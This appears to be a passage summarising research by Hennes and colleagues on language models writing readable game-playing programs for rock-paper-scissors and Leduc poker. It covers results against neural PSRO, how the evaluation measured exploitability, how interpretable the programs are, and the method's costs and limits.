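The programs did much better than neural PSRO in both games. More refinement reduced the worst loss, but in rock-paper-scissors it also reduced average winnings, probably because the programs were optimized against strong opponents instead of weak ones. Showing the model its opponents' source code during revisions raised the average to 159.8. A language model that chose every move itself won 201.0, but it needed 1,000 model calls per match, while a finished program needs none.

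Hennes and colleagues call the worst loss a form of exploitability, but they measure it only against the test opponents. In Leduc, these were a near-equilibrium policy, a player who always calls and one who folds whenever possible. None of them tries to exploit its opponent, so a worst loss of 4.4 is very weak evidence of how much a best response would win.

The main advantage is that people can read the policies. The best Leduc program estimates its chance of winning and how often its opponent folds, then calculates whether a raise is profitable. It stops bluffing against a player who always calls and bluffs constantly against one who always folds. A reader can also see how an opponent might trick it by folding often at first, a weakness that tests against the three opponents could not reveal.

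The method depends on the language model and the prompt, and repeated model calls can be expensive. In rock-paper-scissors, the first-attempt version, which had no information about its opponents, lost 614 points to the opponent it did worst against. The model's original training data probably also included strategies for that game. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the approach can scale to Stratego or StarCraft, where describing the situation and the opponents' strategies may take more text than a model can handle.
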